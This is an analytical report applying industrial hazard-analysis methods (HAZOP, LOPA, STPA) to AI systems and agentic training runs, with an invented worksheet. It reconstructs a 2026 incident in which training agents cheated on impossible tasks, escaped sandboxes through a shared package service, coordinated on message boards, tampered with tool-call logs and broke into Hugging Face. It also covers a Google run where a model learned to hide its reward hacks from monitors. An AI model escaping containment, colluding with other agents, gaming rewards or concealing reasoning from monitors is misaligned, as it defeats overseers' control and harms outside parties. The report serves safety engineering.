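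At the system level, the guidewords work much as they do in a plant. For example, if no data arrives from the camera, the vehicle takes no action and the current pushes it off course. A second guidance system using sound could prevent this. At the lifecycle level, "less" and "more" refer to the amount of data, and "part of" refers to an incomplete definition or setting. Qi and colleagues also add the guidewords "wrong," "invalid," "incomplete," "perturbed" and "incapable." "Incapable" refers to data that nobody can label.

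A wrong label cannot sink a vehicle by itself, so HILLS records its result, low prediction accuracy, as a *latent hazard*, which an analyst must then connect to a system-level accident. Qi and colleagues suggest looking for the same guideword at both levels, so that "no localization" might be connected to "no action." They concede that this works only in the ideal case, because two experts may choose different words for the same problem. They also suggest using a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes with a probability for each link. The probabilities in their example are only illustrative, and they regard using such a network in practice as an open challenge.

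The paper includes 27 sample worksheet rows but does not give a total number of hazards or compare HILLS with another method. Some rows are also uninformative. In one, the deviation is "wrong setting", the latent hazard is an inappropriate hyperparameter, and the cause is a user's mistake with the setting. A developer would still need to know which settings are dangerous and how to recognize them.

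### When somebody causes the deviation on purpose

HILLS uses "perturbed" for data that an outside attacker has changed. At the data-collection node, for example, an attacker might contaminate the training images, and HILLS suggests checking where the data came from. An ordinary HAZOP looks mainly for faults and honest mistakes, so a team may never ask about deliberate tampering.

A *cyber HAZOP* adds deliberate attack to the possible causes. In one method, the team goes back through a finished worksheet and asks, for each row, whether someone with access to the control network could trigger the cause and whether that person could also disable the safeguards.

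In the reactor's "more flow" row, the cause might be an attacker who opens the feed valve, makes the display show 500 kilograms an hour and silences the high-flow alarm. The temperature sensor the team recommended would help only if the attacker could reach neither it nor the second valve through the same network. The relief valve would still open, because it is mechanical and has no network connection.

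An attacker can also be a common cause of failure, for example by using one password to disable two electronic shutoffs that would otherwise fail independently. It is hard to estimate how often attacks will happen because attackers choose their targets and learn from failed attempts.

The same question applies to an AI agent that is looking for a way to raise its score, even though it may not intend any harm. The team would ask what the agent can access and which safeguards it could change with that access.

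### The British proposal for AI in industry

Chambers, the LOPA reviewer at HSE, later turned to AI. Chambers (2025), in *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems*, a conference presentation that does not necessarily reflect HSE policy, argues that HAZOP and FMECA fail to capture four kinds of risk. FMECA is failure mode and effects analysis with an added ranking of how critical each failure is. The four risks are:

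- *Algorithmic uncertainty:* engineers cannot fully predict what the system will decide.
- *Dependence on training data:* gaps or errors in the data can become faults in the system.
- *Adversarial vulnerability:* someone can design an input to fool it.
- *Concept drift:* conditions change until what the system learned no longer fits them.

Chambers adapts four methods and tries them on a small self-driving vehicle that carries parts around a factory. The modified HAZOP adds guidewords such as "misinterpretation," "overconfidence" and "drift." Under "misinterpretation," the vehicle mistakes a reflective floor for open space and hits somebody. Under "overconfidence," it overestimates its clearance around an obstacle and attempts a risky maneuver.

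These words are more specific than "no" or "more," which makes them easier to use but also more like a checklist. "Overconfidence" is roughly "more" applied to the model's confidence, so a team that had listed confidence as a parameter might not need it. "Drift" is a more useful addition because the standard guidewords have no obvious prompt for gradual change.

The modified FMECA multiplies ratings for a failure's severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. A failure to interpret the surroundings scores 9 × 5 × 7 = 315. An attack on the sensors is the most severe of the four failures listed but has the lowest score, 10 × 2 × 8 = 160. That score depends heavily on the frequency rating of 2, which a team would probably find the hardest rating to justify for an attack.

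The LOPA worksheet has a similar weakness. In one scenario, drift causes a dangerous navigation error once in ten years. Four layers stand in the way: an AI anomaly detector, a remote operator, a separate laser-based system and an emergency stop button. With Chambers's PFDs, the collision frequency is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000001 a year

This is ten times better than the target of 0.00001. But Chambers notes that the detector and the main AI could fail together if they learned from similar data. Without credit for the detector, the result only just meets the target. The remote override and the stop button both need a person to react in time. If they depend on the same person and the team credits only one of them, the collision frequency is ten times the target.

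Chambers concludes that engineers can adapt the traditional methods for simple AI systems, but calls this only an initial step. Companies would have to keep monitoring the system, because reassessments at set intervals or after particular events can miss risks that change over time. The presentation describes the case study as practical evidence for the approach, but the worksheets are conceptual, and Chambers does not report using them on an operating vehicle. They show that a team can fill in the forms, which is weaker evidence than finding a hazard that other methods had missed.

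### A frozen design and a changing model

Guidewords seem to work for data flows as well as for pipes, provided that somebody has specified the flows and what each one should do. In the factory-robot study, the analyst never applied "less often" to a message because the diagrams did not specify how often the robot should send one. No guideword for a message's conditions applied either, because the diagrams contained no conditions. A team studying a training run could expect the same trouble wherever the developer has not written down what a tool call may do or what a reward should measure.

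The precedents are much less informative about training itself. SHARD and HAZOP-UML examine systems whose designers specify the intended behaviour. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) also uses an extended HAZOP to help set safety requirements, but its method for assessing the learned component assumes that training is over.

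HILLS comes closer, since it has nodes for collecting data, labeling it and choosing hyperparameters. But it treats these as steps that might produce a poor image-recognition model, which could then endanger a vehicle at sea. This model does not act on other computers during training, and no grader rewards it for finding a shortcut.

Pumfrey's rule about freezing the design is also hard to follow in a training run. A developer can freeze the sandbox software, the network permissions and the grader, then study them much as Pumfrey studied the car brake. But the agent keeps changing, and so does what it sends to all the other parts. Even Chambers's "drift" covers only a system that gets worse as its surroundings change, not one that its developer changes on purpose.

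## A guideword study of an agentic training run

Nobody appears to have published a HAZOP of a frontier training run. A company may have done one privately, but outsiders couldn't know. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends that developers describe their hazard analysis method in their safety frameworks, which suggests they usually don't.

Researchers who considered HAZOP for frontier AI have tended to reject it without trying it. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) leaves out both HAZOP and LOPA because they may be too simplistic for catastrophes with many interacting causes. It cites one earlier HAZOP of AI, which covered test data for computer vision. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) sets HAZOP aside because the method assumes well-defined nodes with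 a clear design intent, and instead uses STPA and two other methods to study a company's internal use of coding agents.

Both objections are reasonable, but the papers address catastrophe or loss of control on a larger scale than a training run. Much of a run is ordinary computing equipment whose purpose engineers can write down. The closest published studies of training also use STPA. *RL-STPA* (2026) covers a drone that learns to navigate and land, and *From Silos to Systems* (2024) covers the development of a model that chooses drug doses.

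The study below illustrates the method on an invented training run. No team met to examine the run, and another analyst would probably divide it differently. Many of the safeguards, however, come from published descriptions of real systems.

### Seven nodes and their intents

Suppose a company trains an agent on 10,000 software and office tasks, with eight rollouts in each group. It runs 2,000 rollouts at a time, and they last 20 minutes on average, so 6,000 finish every hour. (On DeepSeek's platform, Huang and colleagues measured a median lifetime of 17.4 minutes for one common type of sandbox.) The learner updates the weights after every 400 rollouts, or 15 times an hour, and saves a checkpoint every four hours.

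Existing software suggests some of the boundaries between nodes. *ProRL Agent* (2026), which describes a service for running rollouts, divides each one into preparing the sandbox, running the agent, and scoring the output. This division leaves out the services that many rollouts share and everything that happens after the reward, so the study uses seven nodes, with six parameters each.

| Node | Design intent | Parameters |
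|---|---|---|
| Task supply | Give each rollout a task that the agent can solve with the files, tools and network access it has. | Solvability; instructions; files supplied; difficulty; variety; order |
| Sandbox | Run the agent's commands in a fresh environment, for at most one hour, with access only to the destinations listed for that task. | Starting state; reachable destinations; privileges; computing power; working time; location |
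| Supporting services (package store, credentials, web access) | Deliver approved packages and web pages to sandboxes, and carry nothing from one sandbox to another. | Content carried; who can write; credentials; onward connections; capacity; availability |
| Grader and reward | Give 1 to a rollout that did the task as instructed and 0 to any other. | What is rewarded; flow of evidence; release of hidden files; consistency; size of reward; grading time |
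| Weight update | After every 400 checked rollouts, make the high-scoring behavior more likely. | Rollouts included; behavior reinforced; size of change; timing; starting weights; settings |
| Checkpoint store | Save a complete, labeled copy of the weights every four hours and release it only for approved uses. | Contents; label; who can read; later use; frequency; retention |
| Monitoring and shutdown | Read all reasoning and commands, alert staff to serious events within 30 minutes, and pause the run within another 30 unless they confirm that the alarm is false. | Coverage; accuracy; who can read a record; time to alert; authority to stop; time to stop |

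The two time limits in the last row resemble goals OpenAI set itself after its July incident. The limits matter because "late" means little without a deadline.

### Fifteen deviations

The worksheet uses each of the eleven guidewords at least once. It contains only a small part of what a full study would produce.

| Node | Guideword and deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguard | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
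| Task supply | No: the task has no solvable path | A file is missing or blocked | Only unintended methods can earn a reward | Reference solution passes the tests | Task team: solve a sample from inside the agent's sandbox |
| Task supply | As well as: the task files include the answer | Whoever built the environment left notes behind | Agents copy the answer | Cleaning step before packaging | Task team: search finished packages for answers |
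| Sandbox | More: the agent works for ten hours | Staff raise the limit to measure its full ability | It runs out of ordinary approaches and tries prohibited ones | One-hour default limit | Security team: repeat containment tests at the new limit |
| Sandbox | Less: too little computing power | Crowded machine | Tests time out and correct work scores 0 | Reserved minimum | Platform team: rerun some failures on an idle machine |
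| Sandbox | After: wide network access continues after setup | Change of permissions fails | Agent can reach unapproved destinations | Separate rules for each stage | Platform team: start the agent only once a test connection fails |
| Sandbox | Other than: the sandbox runs in a rented cloud | Demand exceeds the company's own capacity | Network block may be missing there | Same sandbox software in both places | Platform team: test the block in both places |
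| Supporting services | As well as: the package store carries messages as well as packages | Sandboxes can write to it | Agents share answers or combine their efforts | Access log | Security team: remove write access and check for other shared storage |
| Grader and reward | Other than: unintended behavior earns the reward | Tests check the result but not the method | Update reinforces the behavior | Automated tests | Grading team: read a sample of successful rollouts |
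| Grader and reward | Reverse: the submission changes the grader | Grading takes place where the agent worked | False scores | Second, fresh sandbox | Grading team: use protected copies of the tests |
| Grader and reward | Early: hidden project history returns before the agent stops | Grading starts while the agent's programs are running | Agent finds the accepted repair | History hidden during work | Grading team: end all the agent's programs first |
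| Weight update | Before: the learner uses a rollout before the monitor reads it | Monitor has a backlog | Bad behavior changes the weights before anyone sees the alert | None | Training team: hold each rollout until the monitor clears it |
| Checkpoint store | Other than: staff use a checkpoint for an unapproved purpose | Label omits known bad behavior | A later model inherits it | Access list | Training team: record findings on the label and block use |
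| Monitoring and shutdown | Part of: the monitor reads commands but not reasoning | Reasoning log fails for one task type | Monitor misses plans that look harmless as commands | Daily count of records | Monitoring team: pause task types with missing records |
| Monitoring and shutdown | As well as: agents can read the logs as well as staff | Logs are inside the sandbox | Agents find answers or learn what the monitor checks | File permissions | Monitoring team: move the logs outside |
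| Monitoring and shutdown | Late: the run stops three hours after it should | Nobody answers the alert at night | More harmful actions and more updates | On-call schedule | Training team: pause automatically if nobody answers |

Several rows come from ordinary questions about DeepSeek's platform. Huang and colleagues use agents to build many of the training environments, so they clean out leftover data before packaging and give these agents separate accounts. When the company's own machines are more than 80 percent busy, the platform sends some new sandboxes to rented machines. Nothing suggests that the network rules fail there, but a HAZOP team would want to see them tested. The platform can also change a sandbox's network permissions between stages, which is useful, but a change could come late or not at all.

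The hidden history comes from *LEGO-RL*, whose software restores it when grading needs it. The "early" row covers the case where the agent, or a program it started, is still running when the history is restored. The "less" row matters because resource settings can change scores, as they did in studies of coding evaluations cited by Yan and colleagues. In training, a correct solution that times out scores 0, so the update can make correct work less likely.

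### A task that nobody can solve

Suppose an agent is asked to total last year's sales from a missing file. The team first asks whether this could really happen. It could if a builder forgot the file, a network rule blocked a link to it, or the service that delivers it was down. Huang and colleagues warn that service outages can make agents fail tasks and so corrupt the reward. OpenAI tries to fix faulty tasks but says the scale of its runs makes it difficult to ensure that every task is solvable as intended.

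At first the fault does no harm. All eight rollouts in the group score 0, which is also the group's average, so none of them has an advantage and the weights stay as they were. Some training methods discard such groups altogether. But suppose one agent then finds the total in an answer file that it was not supposed to open:

average reward = 1 ÷ 8 = 0.125

standard deviation = √(0.125 × 0.875) ≈ 0.33

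advantage = (1 − 0.125) ÷ 0.33 ≈ +2.65

When two of the eight succeed, each success has an advantage of only +1.73. The calculation gives rarer successes larger advantages, which helps a model learn from the occasional solution to a hard problem. On an impossible task, though, an agent can succeed only by cheating. The model therefore learns nothing from the task until an agent cheats, and training then reinforces the cheating more strongly than it would reinforce honest work on an easier task.

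The team next asks whether anyone would notice, and the answer is probably no. A task with no successes looks the same whether it is impossible or just hard, and the first cheat looks like progress. The existing safeguard, checking a reference solution, doesn't help much. It shows that a correct answer would pass the tests, but the person who wrote that answer may have had the sales file.

The recommended action is to solve a sample of tasks from inside the sandbox, with the agent's own tools and permissions. A sample will miss some faulty tasks, so the team might also hold back the first success on any task that has failed 64 times until someone reads the rollout. If one task in 100 met this condition, staff would have 100 rollouts to read. This would also delay genuine first solutions to hard problems, which the developer most wants the model to learn from.

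A third idea is to let the agent report that a task is impossible and give it a small reward, say 0.2, for doing so. This seems safer than leaving cheating as the only way to score. But if one agent in a group of eight makes the report and the rest score 0, the advantage is:

(0.2 − 0.025) ÷ 0.066 ≈ +2.65

Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the effect of the smaller reward, so the report gets exactly the same advantage as a full success. On a task that is hard but possible, the model would learn to give up. The Grindsted researchers' advice to reanalyze solutions applies here too. A better version might reward the report only on tasks that staff have deliberately made impossible, although an agent could then learn to recognize those tasks.

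### A shutdown that comes late

The second example starts with a serious event at 2:00 a.m. If everything works as intended, staff get an alert by 2:30 and pause the run by 3:00. In that hour, 6,000 rollouts finish and the learner makes 15 updates. If the pause comes three hours late, the totals are 24,000 rollouts and 60 updates.

"Late" has several possible causes, and each needs a different fix. The monitor may have a backlog, the alert may go to someone who is asleep, or the person who receives it may hesitate to stop an expensive run. OpenAI addresses hesitation by expecting staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It is also working on a system that would end evaluations if nobody responds, and on tools to find and halt all work of a given type.

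The command to stop may also fail to stop everything. On DeepSeek's newer setup, the software that runs the agents is separate from the training job on the graphics processors, so an interruption to training doesn't destroy hours of an agent's work. But ending the training job doesn't necessarily end the programs that agents started in their sandboxes. The training software can ask every sandbox to pause, but Huang and colleagues designed this feature to save memory, and any later request wakes the sandbox automatically. A HAZOP team would ask whether this pause is adequate in an emergency. It would also add a "part of" row for a shutdown that stops the training job but not the sandboxes.

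Even a complete shutdown does not undo the updates. Closing a reactor's feed valve leaves the vessel unchanged, but a model has already learned from the event by the time staff pause training, so they would have to return to a checkpoint from before the behavior began. With checkpoints every four hours and a one-hour shutdown, they could lose up to five hours of training, or 75 updates. The team would therefore recommend that a serious alert stop the weight updates immediately, before anyone decides about the rest of the run. Holding the updates for an hour uses some computing time, but staff can easily resume them if the alarm was false.

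This plan works only if the behavior has a clear beginning. If it developed gradually over several weeks, the company may not have a clean checkpoint.

### Stating the intent of learned behavior

Most of the deviations in the worksheet depart from something definite, such as a time limit or a list of destinations, but "unintended behavior earns the reward" does not. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) suggests that the idea of deviation works for conventional systems because their scope is narrow enough for people to say what the system is deviating from. It also suggests that extending the idea to general-purpose AI would need more research.

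*From Silos to Systems*, a drug-dosing study, has a scope tight enough that a HAZOP team would have found both of its hazards with two guidewords, "more" for a dose larger than the patient needs and "less" for a smaller one. These guidewords work because a dose has a right amount, which most office tasks don't have.

Suppose the agent has to make a monthly report run in under ten seconds. The grader runs the report on sample data, checks the figures and measures the time. The agent could:

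- rewrite a slow part of the program;
- remove an error check that the sample data never triggers;
- store the correct figures for the sample data and print them.

All three pass. Everyone would accept the first and call the last one cheating, but a team might well disagree about the error check, which could be useless or could be the only thing that catches a corrupted file once a year. The intent has to settle such questions in advance for all 10,000 of the company's tasks.

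McDermid and colleagues treat reward hacking as a class of deviations, which analysts must turn into specific failures for each application. By that standard, the team would need to split the worksheet's row on unintended behavior into separate rows for each type of task, and even then the list could be incomplete. *ARGOS* (2026) makes a similar point about robots that follow spoken or written instructions. Hazard analyses usually start from a fixed list of functions, but the user's instructions determine what these robots do.

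A partial solution is to write the intent as limits on what the agent may touch, such as *The agent reads only the task files, changes only the project folder, and contacts only the package store.* Staff can observe what the agent reads, changes, and contacts, and can apply the guidewords to each. For "more than the project folder", an engineer can look for causes such as excessive permissions. The statement also rules out the unauthorized answer file in the sales task without requiring anyone to define cheating.

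It does not cover the missing error check, because that change is inside the project folder. Carlucci and colleagues' objection therefore seems right about the quality and honesty of the agent's work, but too pessimistic about the sandbox, the services and the shutdown.

### A node that changes during the study

Engineers usually know roughly how a valve will wear, but nobody knows in advance everything an agent will learn, which limits how long a finding about the agent stays valid. If the team tests the sandbox with the starting model and finds that the agent never tampers with the grader, the finding applies only to that model. After another week of training, the model may have changed enough to make the finding wrong, even if nobody has changed the sandbox or the grader.

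The team may also choose a parameter that stays constant while something else changes. OpenAI reviewed one of its runs and found that the overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents had stayed roughly constant, while the more serious kind, such as sharing data that agents were not supposed to share, had risen sharply. A team that watched only for "more messages" would have seen almost no change, but it could have seen the rise if it had also listed message content as a parameter.

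Training can also affect the monitoring node. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), an essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer, distinguishes evident failures from hidden ones. A driver notices a flat tire immediately but may not notice a flat spare until it is needed. The essay argues that training a model to pass tests for bad behavior also rewards it for hiding the behavior, so an evident failure can become a hidden one. If the learner in the invented run penalized every rollout that the monitor flagged, a fall in flags could mean that agents were cheating less or that the monitor was catching less of the cheating. The essay does not measure this effect, but a HAZOP team could reasonably record it as a cause of "less accuracy".

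The obvious remedy is to repeat the study, which *RL-STPA* builds into its method. After each set of countermeasures, the analysts divide the task again and look for new unsafe actions, until the results meet their safety criteria. That may be manageable for one drone, but the invented run produces a checkpoint every four hours. Primatech estimates that a team needs two to four hours for a medium node, so the team would get through one or two of the seven nodes before the next checkpoint.

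A more practical approach is to mark the rows that depend on the agent's abilities or habits and attach an automated test to each. The team would meet again only when a result crossed a limit. OpenAI plans something like this for its reinforcement-learning runs, with severity thresholds that would determine whether the company contains a problem immediately, corrects it during training or deals with it before the next run. These thresholds resemble a plant's safe operating limits but are harder to set. The reactor's limit of 720 kilograms an hour came from a heat calculation, and nobody has an equivalent calculation for how much cheating is tolerable in a run.

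### 462 combinations

The size of the full study is easy to calculate:

7 nodes × 6 parameters × 11 guidewords = 462 combinations

This is before the team considers causes. With three causes for each deviation, the worksheet would have 1,386 entries.

Many combinations are meaningless. In Guiochet's three robot projects, the analysts could interpret between 6 and 45 percent of the deviations. The same range here would leave 28 to 208. Pumfrey's car-brake study took four hours per deviation, and at that rate the work would take 112 to 832 hours. A company that spends months preparing a run could spend that long on the analysis at least once.

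The larger problem is that the single node "task supply" stands for thousands of different tasks. In one week, DeepSeek's platform served more than 155,000 task workspaces, each with its own code and software. If a team treated every workspace as a separate node with six parameters, it would have to examine over ten million combinations. McDermid and colleagues call safety analysis by hand "intractable" at the scale and pace of general-purpose AI. They propose tools that inject simulated deviations into models, and perhaps AI that searches for new classes of deviation. A program could, for example, remove one file from each of 1,000 tasks and record what the agents do. But McDermid and colleagues also warn that two models trained on the same data are likely to have similar limitations, so an AI analyst might overlook the same things as the agent it studies.

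A team working by hand would have to screen the combinations. It could strike out the meaningless ones, such as "reverse difficulty", and merge duplicates, since a missing file, a blocked link and a service outage all produce an unsolvable task. It could then group the tasks that share a grader and a set of network permissions, and study one example from each group. This would make the work manageable, but it would miss a fault in a single task, and one faulty task may be enough to teach the model a bad habit.

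Two other shortcuts are less useful than they seem. Qi and colleagues allow a team to skip the details of the learned model if it has found and mitigated all the hazards at the level of the whole system. SHARD drops internal messages that cannot make any output dangerous. But the outputs of a training run include the checkpoint, and almost anything that affects a reward also affects the checkpoint. Even if a sandbox contained all of the agent's actions, the habits the agent learned there would still leave the sandbox in the weights.

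Screening also depends on what the people doing it can imagine. A leader with 462 combinations to get through could easily strike out "as well as" for a package store, thinking of the store only as a way to deliver packages. The combination makes sense only to someone who asks what else an agent could do with a place that other agents can read. Judgments of likelihood can also become outdated. The team may reasonably drop a combination on the first day because the agent couldn't do what it describes, but the agent may be able to do it a month later.

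The most serious loss would come from a combination of deviations that each look harmless. An impossible task wastes a little computing time. Ten hours of work gives an agent a fair chance at a hard problem. A shared package store that accepts files is convenient, and a slow shutdown does no damage if nothing goes wrong overnight. Someone who judged these four rows separately could dismiss all of them. Together, they describe agents that have no legitimate way to finish, plenty of time, a way to help one another, and nobody to stop them until morning.

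A safer rule is to strike out only the combinations that nobody on the team can interpret. The team could still postpone unlikely ones, but it should record why, and what change in the agent, the tasks or the time limits would lead it to reconsider them.

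## Would such a study have found the failures of 2026?

All four deviations that a hurried team might have dismissed occurred at OpenAI between May and July 2026, and by the end agents had gained access to another company's systems. The worksheet for the invented run lists all four, but it draws partly on OpenAI's account of the incident, so it isn't evidence that HAZOP would have found them in advance.

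Four questions help judge fairly whether a team without hindsight would have found each failure. Did the study cover the part of the system that failed? Does a standard guideword produce the deviation? Could the team have known the cause before launch? Would it have judged the cause credible? A study can meet the first two conditions and still prevent nothing, because companies mostly act on the hazards they find credible.

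### From a missing file to another company's servers

On May 8, OpenAI gave an agent in a training run a spreadsheet task that depended on files from the internet. The sandbox had no internet access, so OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible to do as written. The agent tried to get out of the sandbox through a package service that many sandboxes shared. It failed, but it left a file on the service. Four days later, an agent in another run needed a protein database that was missing, and left a note on the service asking other agents to upload it. Other agents began finding such notes on May 13, and over time the notes became a message board.

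The agents could use the board without breaking anything, because OpenAI had given many workloads the same credential for the package service, and that credential was enough to leave and read notes. By May 26, agents were also using the service to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team noticed an agent using the board and some forbidden internet access.

The next stage happened during an evaluation on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran it without the filters that normally block such work. On June 26, agents under evaluation started from the shared credential and gained administrator rights over the package service. A security tool raised an alert on June 27. Responders traced it to the ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the service as a message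 board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

Heavy agent activity continued for another week, until it knocked out the package service late on July 4. This time, responders discovered the administrator-level takeover. On July 5 and 6, OpenAI rebuilt the service, stopped giving the shared credential to new workloads and blocked the weakness that the agents had used. It restarted its cyber evaluations on July 7.

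Agents reached the internet again early on July 8 and set up a new message board later that day. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran commands on its production systems and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI did not detect any of this until July 19, when agents' actions against its own infrastructure set off an alert. Responders began stopping the evaluations about five and a half hours later. Hugging Face had announced a break-in on July 16, and OpenAI connected it to the agents on July 20.

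### What outsiders could check

OpenAI let two employees of METR, an organization that evaluates frontier models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigate the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the July message board. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the great majority did not use the board or join the attack.

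These counts are probably about right. The investigators picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agent that had written each one, and concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board.

The investigators are less sure of what the attacking agents were trying to do. They had six days at OpenAI and transcripts often millions of words long, so they used AI agents for most of the reading and did not catch those agents' mistakes for some time. The agents that read the transcripts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators could not question the other, an internal research model that accounted for about 95 percent of the attacking agents. They think the attackers mainly wanted to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked, whereas OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions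 to copy.

OpenAI also limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13 and excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards from its scope. Nearly all the data came from July 7 or later. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, although the investigators say they marked any removal that was important to their conclusions. OpenAI's own account is therefore the main evidence for the events of May and the decision of June 27, which matter most for a hazard study.

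### Six failures, four questions

| Failure | Within the study? | Guideword | Cause knowable before launch? | Credible to a team? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some tasks have no intended solution | Yes | No solvable path | Yes | As a waste of computing time |
| Package service carries messages | Only if the team studies shared services | As well as | Yes, sandboxes could leave notes there | Doubtful in May |
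| Package service leads to the internet | Only if the team studies shared services | More reachable destinations | In general, but not the specific flaws | Yes, for agents trained to find flaws |
| One credential works for many workloads | Only if the team studies shared services | More workloads per credential | Yes, OpenAI designed it that way | Probably as a minor weakness |
| Training rewards the use of improvised channels | Only if the team studies training and evaluation together | Other than the intended behavior | No | Probably not |
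| The run continues after an alert | Yes | Late | Yes | Yes |

Finding four of the six failures would have depended on where the team drew the study's boundary, in three cases because the failures involved shared services. A team that examined one sandbox at a time could easily miss a service outside all the sandboxes, as the Grindsted team missed the tank next to its unit.

A team studying only the July evaluation would also have taken the model being tested as given, without examining how training had shaped it. The research model behind most of the attack had trained during the weeks when the first message board and its internet access existed. OpenAI later reviewed that training and found that some agents had learned to use improvised channels and that the training updates had reinforced this. It concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

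The unsolvable tasks were the easiest cause to discover in advance. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22 percent, according to OpenAI. Yet 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Compared with one of the other 700 tasks, a never-solved task was this many times as likely to come up:

(93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Impossibility may not explain all of this, because hard tasks also keep agents working longer, and OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the board. Unsolved tasks are also not necessarily impossible. Wijk and colleagues report that the benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the targets are impossible to attack through the intended flaw. That would be at least 269 tasks, 71 more than were never solved. Either the estimate is too high or models reached some of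 the correct answers by another route.

Still, a team with the records of earlier attempts could have known that many tasks had no obvious solution. It might not have done much about them, because an unsolvable task in an evaluation lowers every model's score by the same amount. A reasonable team could have written only "wasted computing time" in the consequences column.

A team may also underestimate rare behavior by asking whether *an* agent would do such a thing, when it should ask whether *any* agent would. Suppose one agent in 10,000 tries to start a message board. Among 20,000 agents, the chance that at least one tries is:

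1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^20,000 ≈ 0.86

One agent may be enough to cause a failure if others join in. Wijk and colleagues found that a single agent set up the main July board and that over 50 others were using it within a few hours. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack took part in it. HAZOP has no guideword for behavior that spreads from one rollout to the next, though a team could have written "carry nothing from one sandbox to another" into the design intent, as in the invented run.

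Although the worksheet for the invented run drew on the incident, it missed the possibility that agents would alter records of their own tool calls. Agents had deliberately done this in about 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues reviewed, though all the cases they found were small tests and easy to spot. OpenAI says that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. The two accounts may refer to different logs. The invented run's monitoring node has a parameter for who can *read* a record but none for who can *change* one, so applying the guidewords could not produce this deviation. Baybutt described this weakness, in which a team finds only the deviations that its parameters allow.

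### Which rows would have ranked high

A table that lists everything predicts nothing. Suppose a study produces 100 meaningful deviations, four of them later contribute to an accident, and the company has time to fix 20. If it chose the 20 by lottery, the chance of missing all four would be:

(80 × 79 × 78 × 77) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98 × 97) ≈ 0.40

So even a lottery would fix at least one of the four 60 percent of the time, and the company could then truthfully say that its study had identified part of the accident. The lottery would fix all four only about once in 800 draws. Showing that a team's judgment is better than a lottery requires a ranking written down before the event.

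No such ranking for OpenAI's runs is public, but the company's controls give some idea of what it worried about. It designed its sandbox network to prevent uncontrolled outbound traffic, so "more reachable destinations" would surely have ranked high. But a team would naturally have listed the package service as an existing safeguard, because it let agents install software without contacting public sites. To find the hazard, someone would have had to ask what would happen if that safeguard became a way out of the sandbox.

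The other rows involve things that OpenAI had chosen or accepted. It shared one credential by design. It tried to fix faulty training tasks but knew that some would remain, and it had concentrated its monitoring of reasoning on staff use of coding agents. A HAZOP team of the people who had made these choices would probably have ranked them as minor. Adding a senior engineer from outside the project, as Primatech suggests, might have helped.

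The answer also depends on when the study took place. In early May, the agents were filling in spreadsheets and looking for a protein file. A team would have needed a lot of imagination to see them as a threat to the company's network, or to predict that they would leave notes for one another. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. The count makes the general behavior credible, but it came out after the attack, and a team in May would have known of fewer cases. Even Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence about what was surprising about the incident.

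By June 26, the same hazard should have ranked near the top. OpenAI was about to run agents whose task was to attack software, with the usual filters off and a shared service they could reach. In a cyber HAZOP, analysts ask whether someone with access could trigger the cause and disable the safeguards. That was easy to imagine here, because the model with access was being tested for exactly that skill. An internal team had also seen forbidden internet access a month earlier.

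By July 7, a team would have needed no foresight, because agents had already used the package service for messages, reached the internet through it and taken it over. The team would have ranked these rows high if its members had known this.

The restart also shows the limits of a single good fix. Removing the shared credential was sensible, and a HAZOP might well have recommended it. On July 6, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed, so a quick check that afternoon would have been reassuring. About 35 hours later, agents got through using a separate flaw that nobody at OpenAI had known about.

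No hazard study could have listed that flaw as a specific cause. But a team can start from the deviation and suppose that the service has some unknown flaw. The team would then recommend a second barrier beyond the service, which would be useful whichever flaw the agents found. This is an advantage of starting in the middle of the accident sequence, a habit that Baybutt considered counterintuitive. The approach works only if the team accepts "unknown flaw in the package service" as a credible cause, and many teams would dismiss it as speculation.

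### A penalty on the written reasoning

Google disclosed a less visible failure in October 2026. In one small training run, which was not part of any production model, a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts had accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents Google's safety work on its new model, and the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026) gives the details.

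According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent over the course of training, while features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking rose by 26 percent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 percent to about 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the training process did not have access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

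To estimate roughly how this could affect a monitor that relies on the model mentioning its hacks, suppose a sample had 100 hacks at the start and the number rose by the same 26 percent as the features.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Hacks the model mentions | 89 | 80 |
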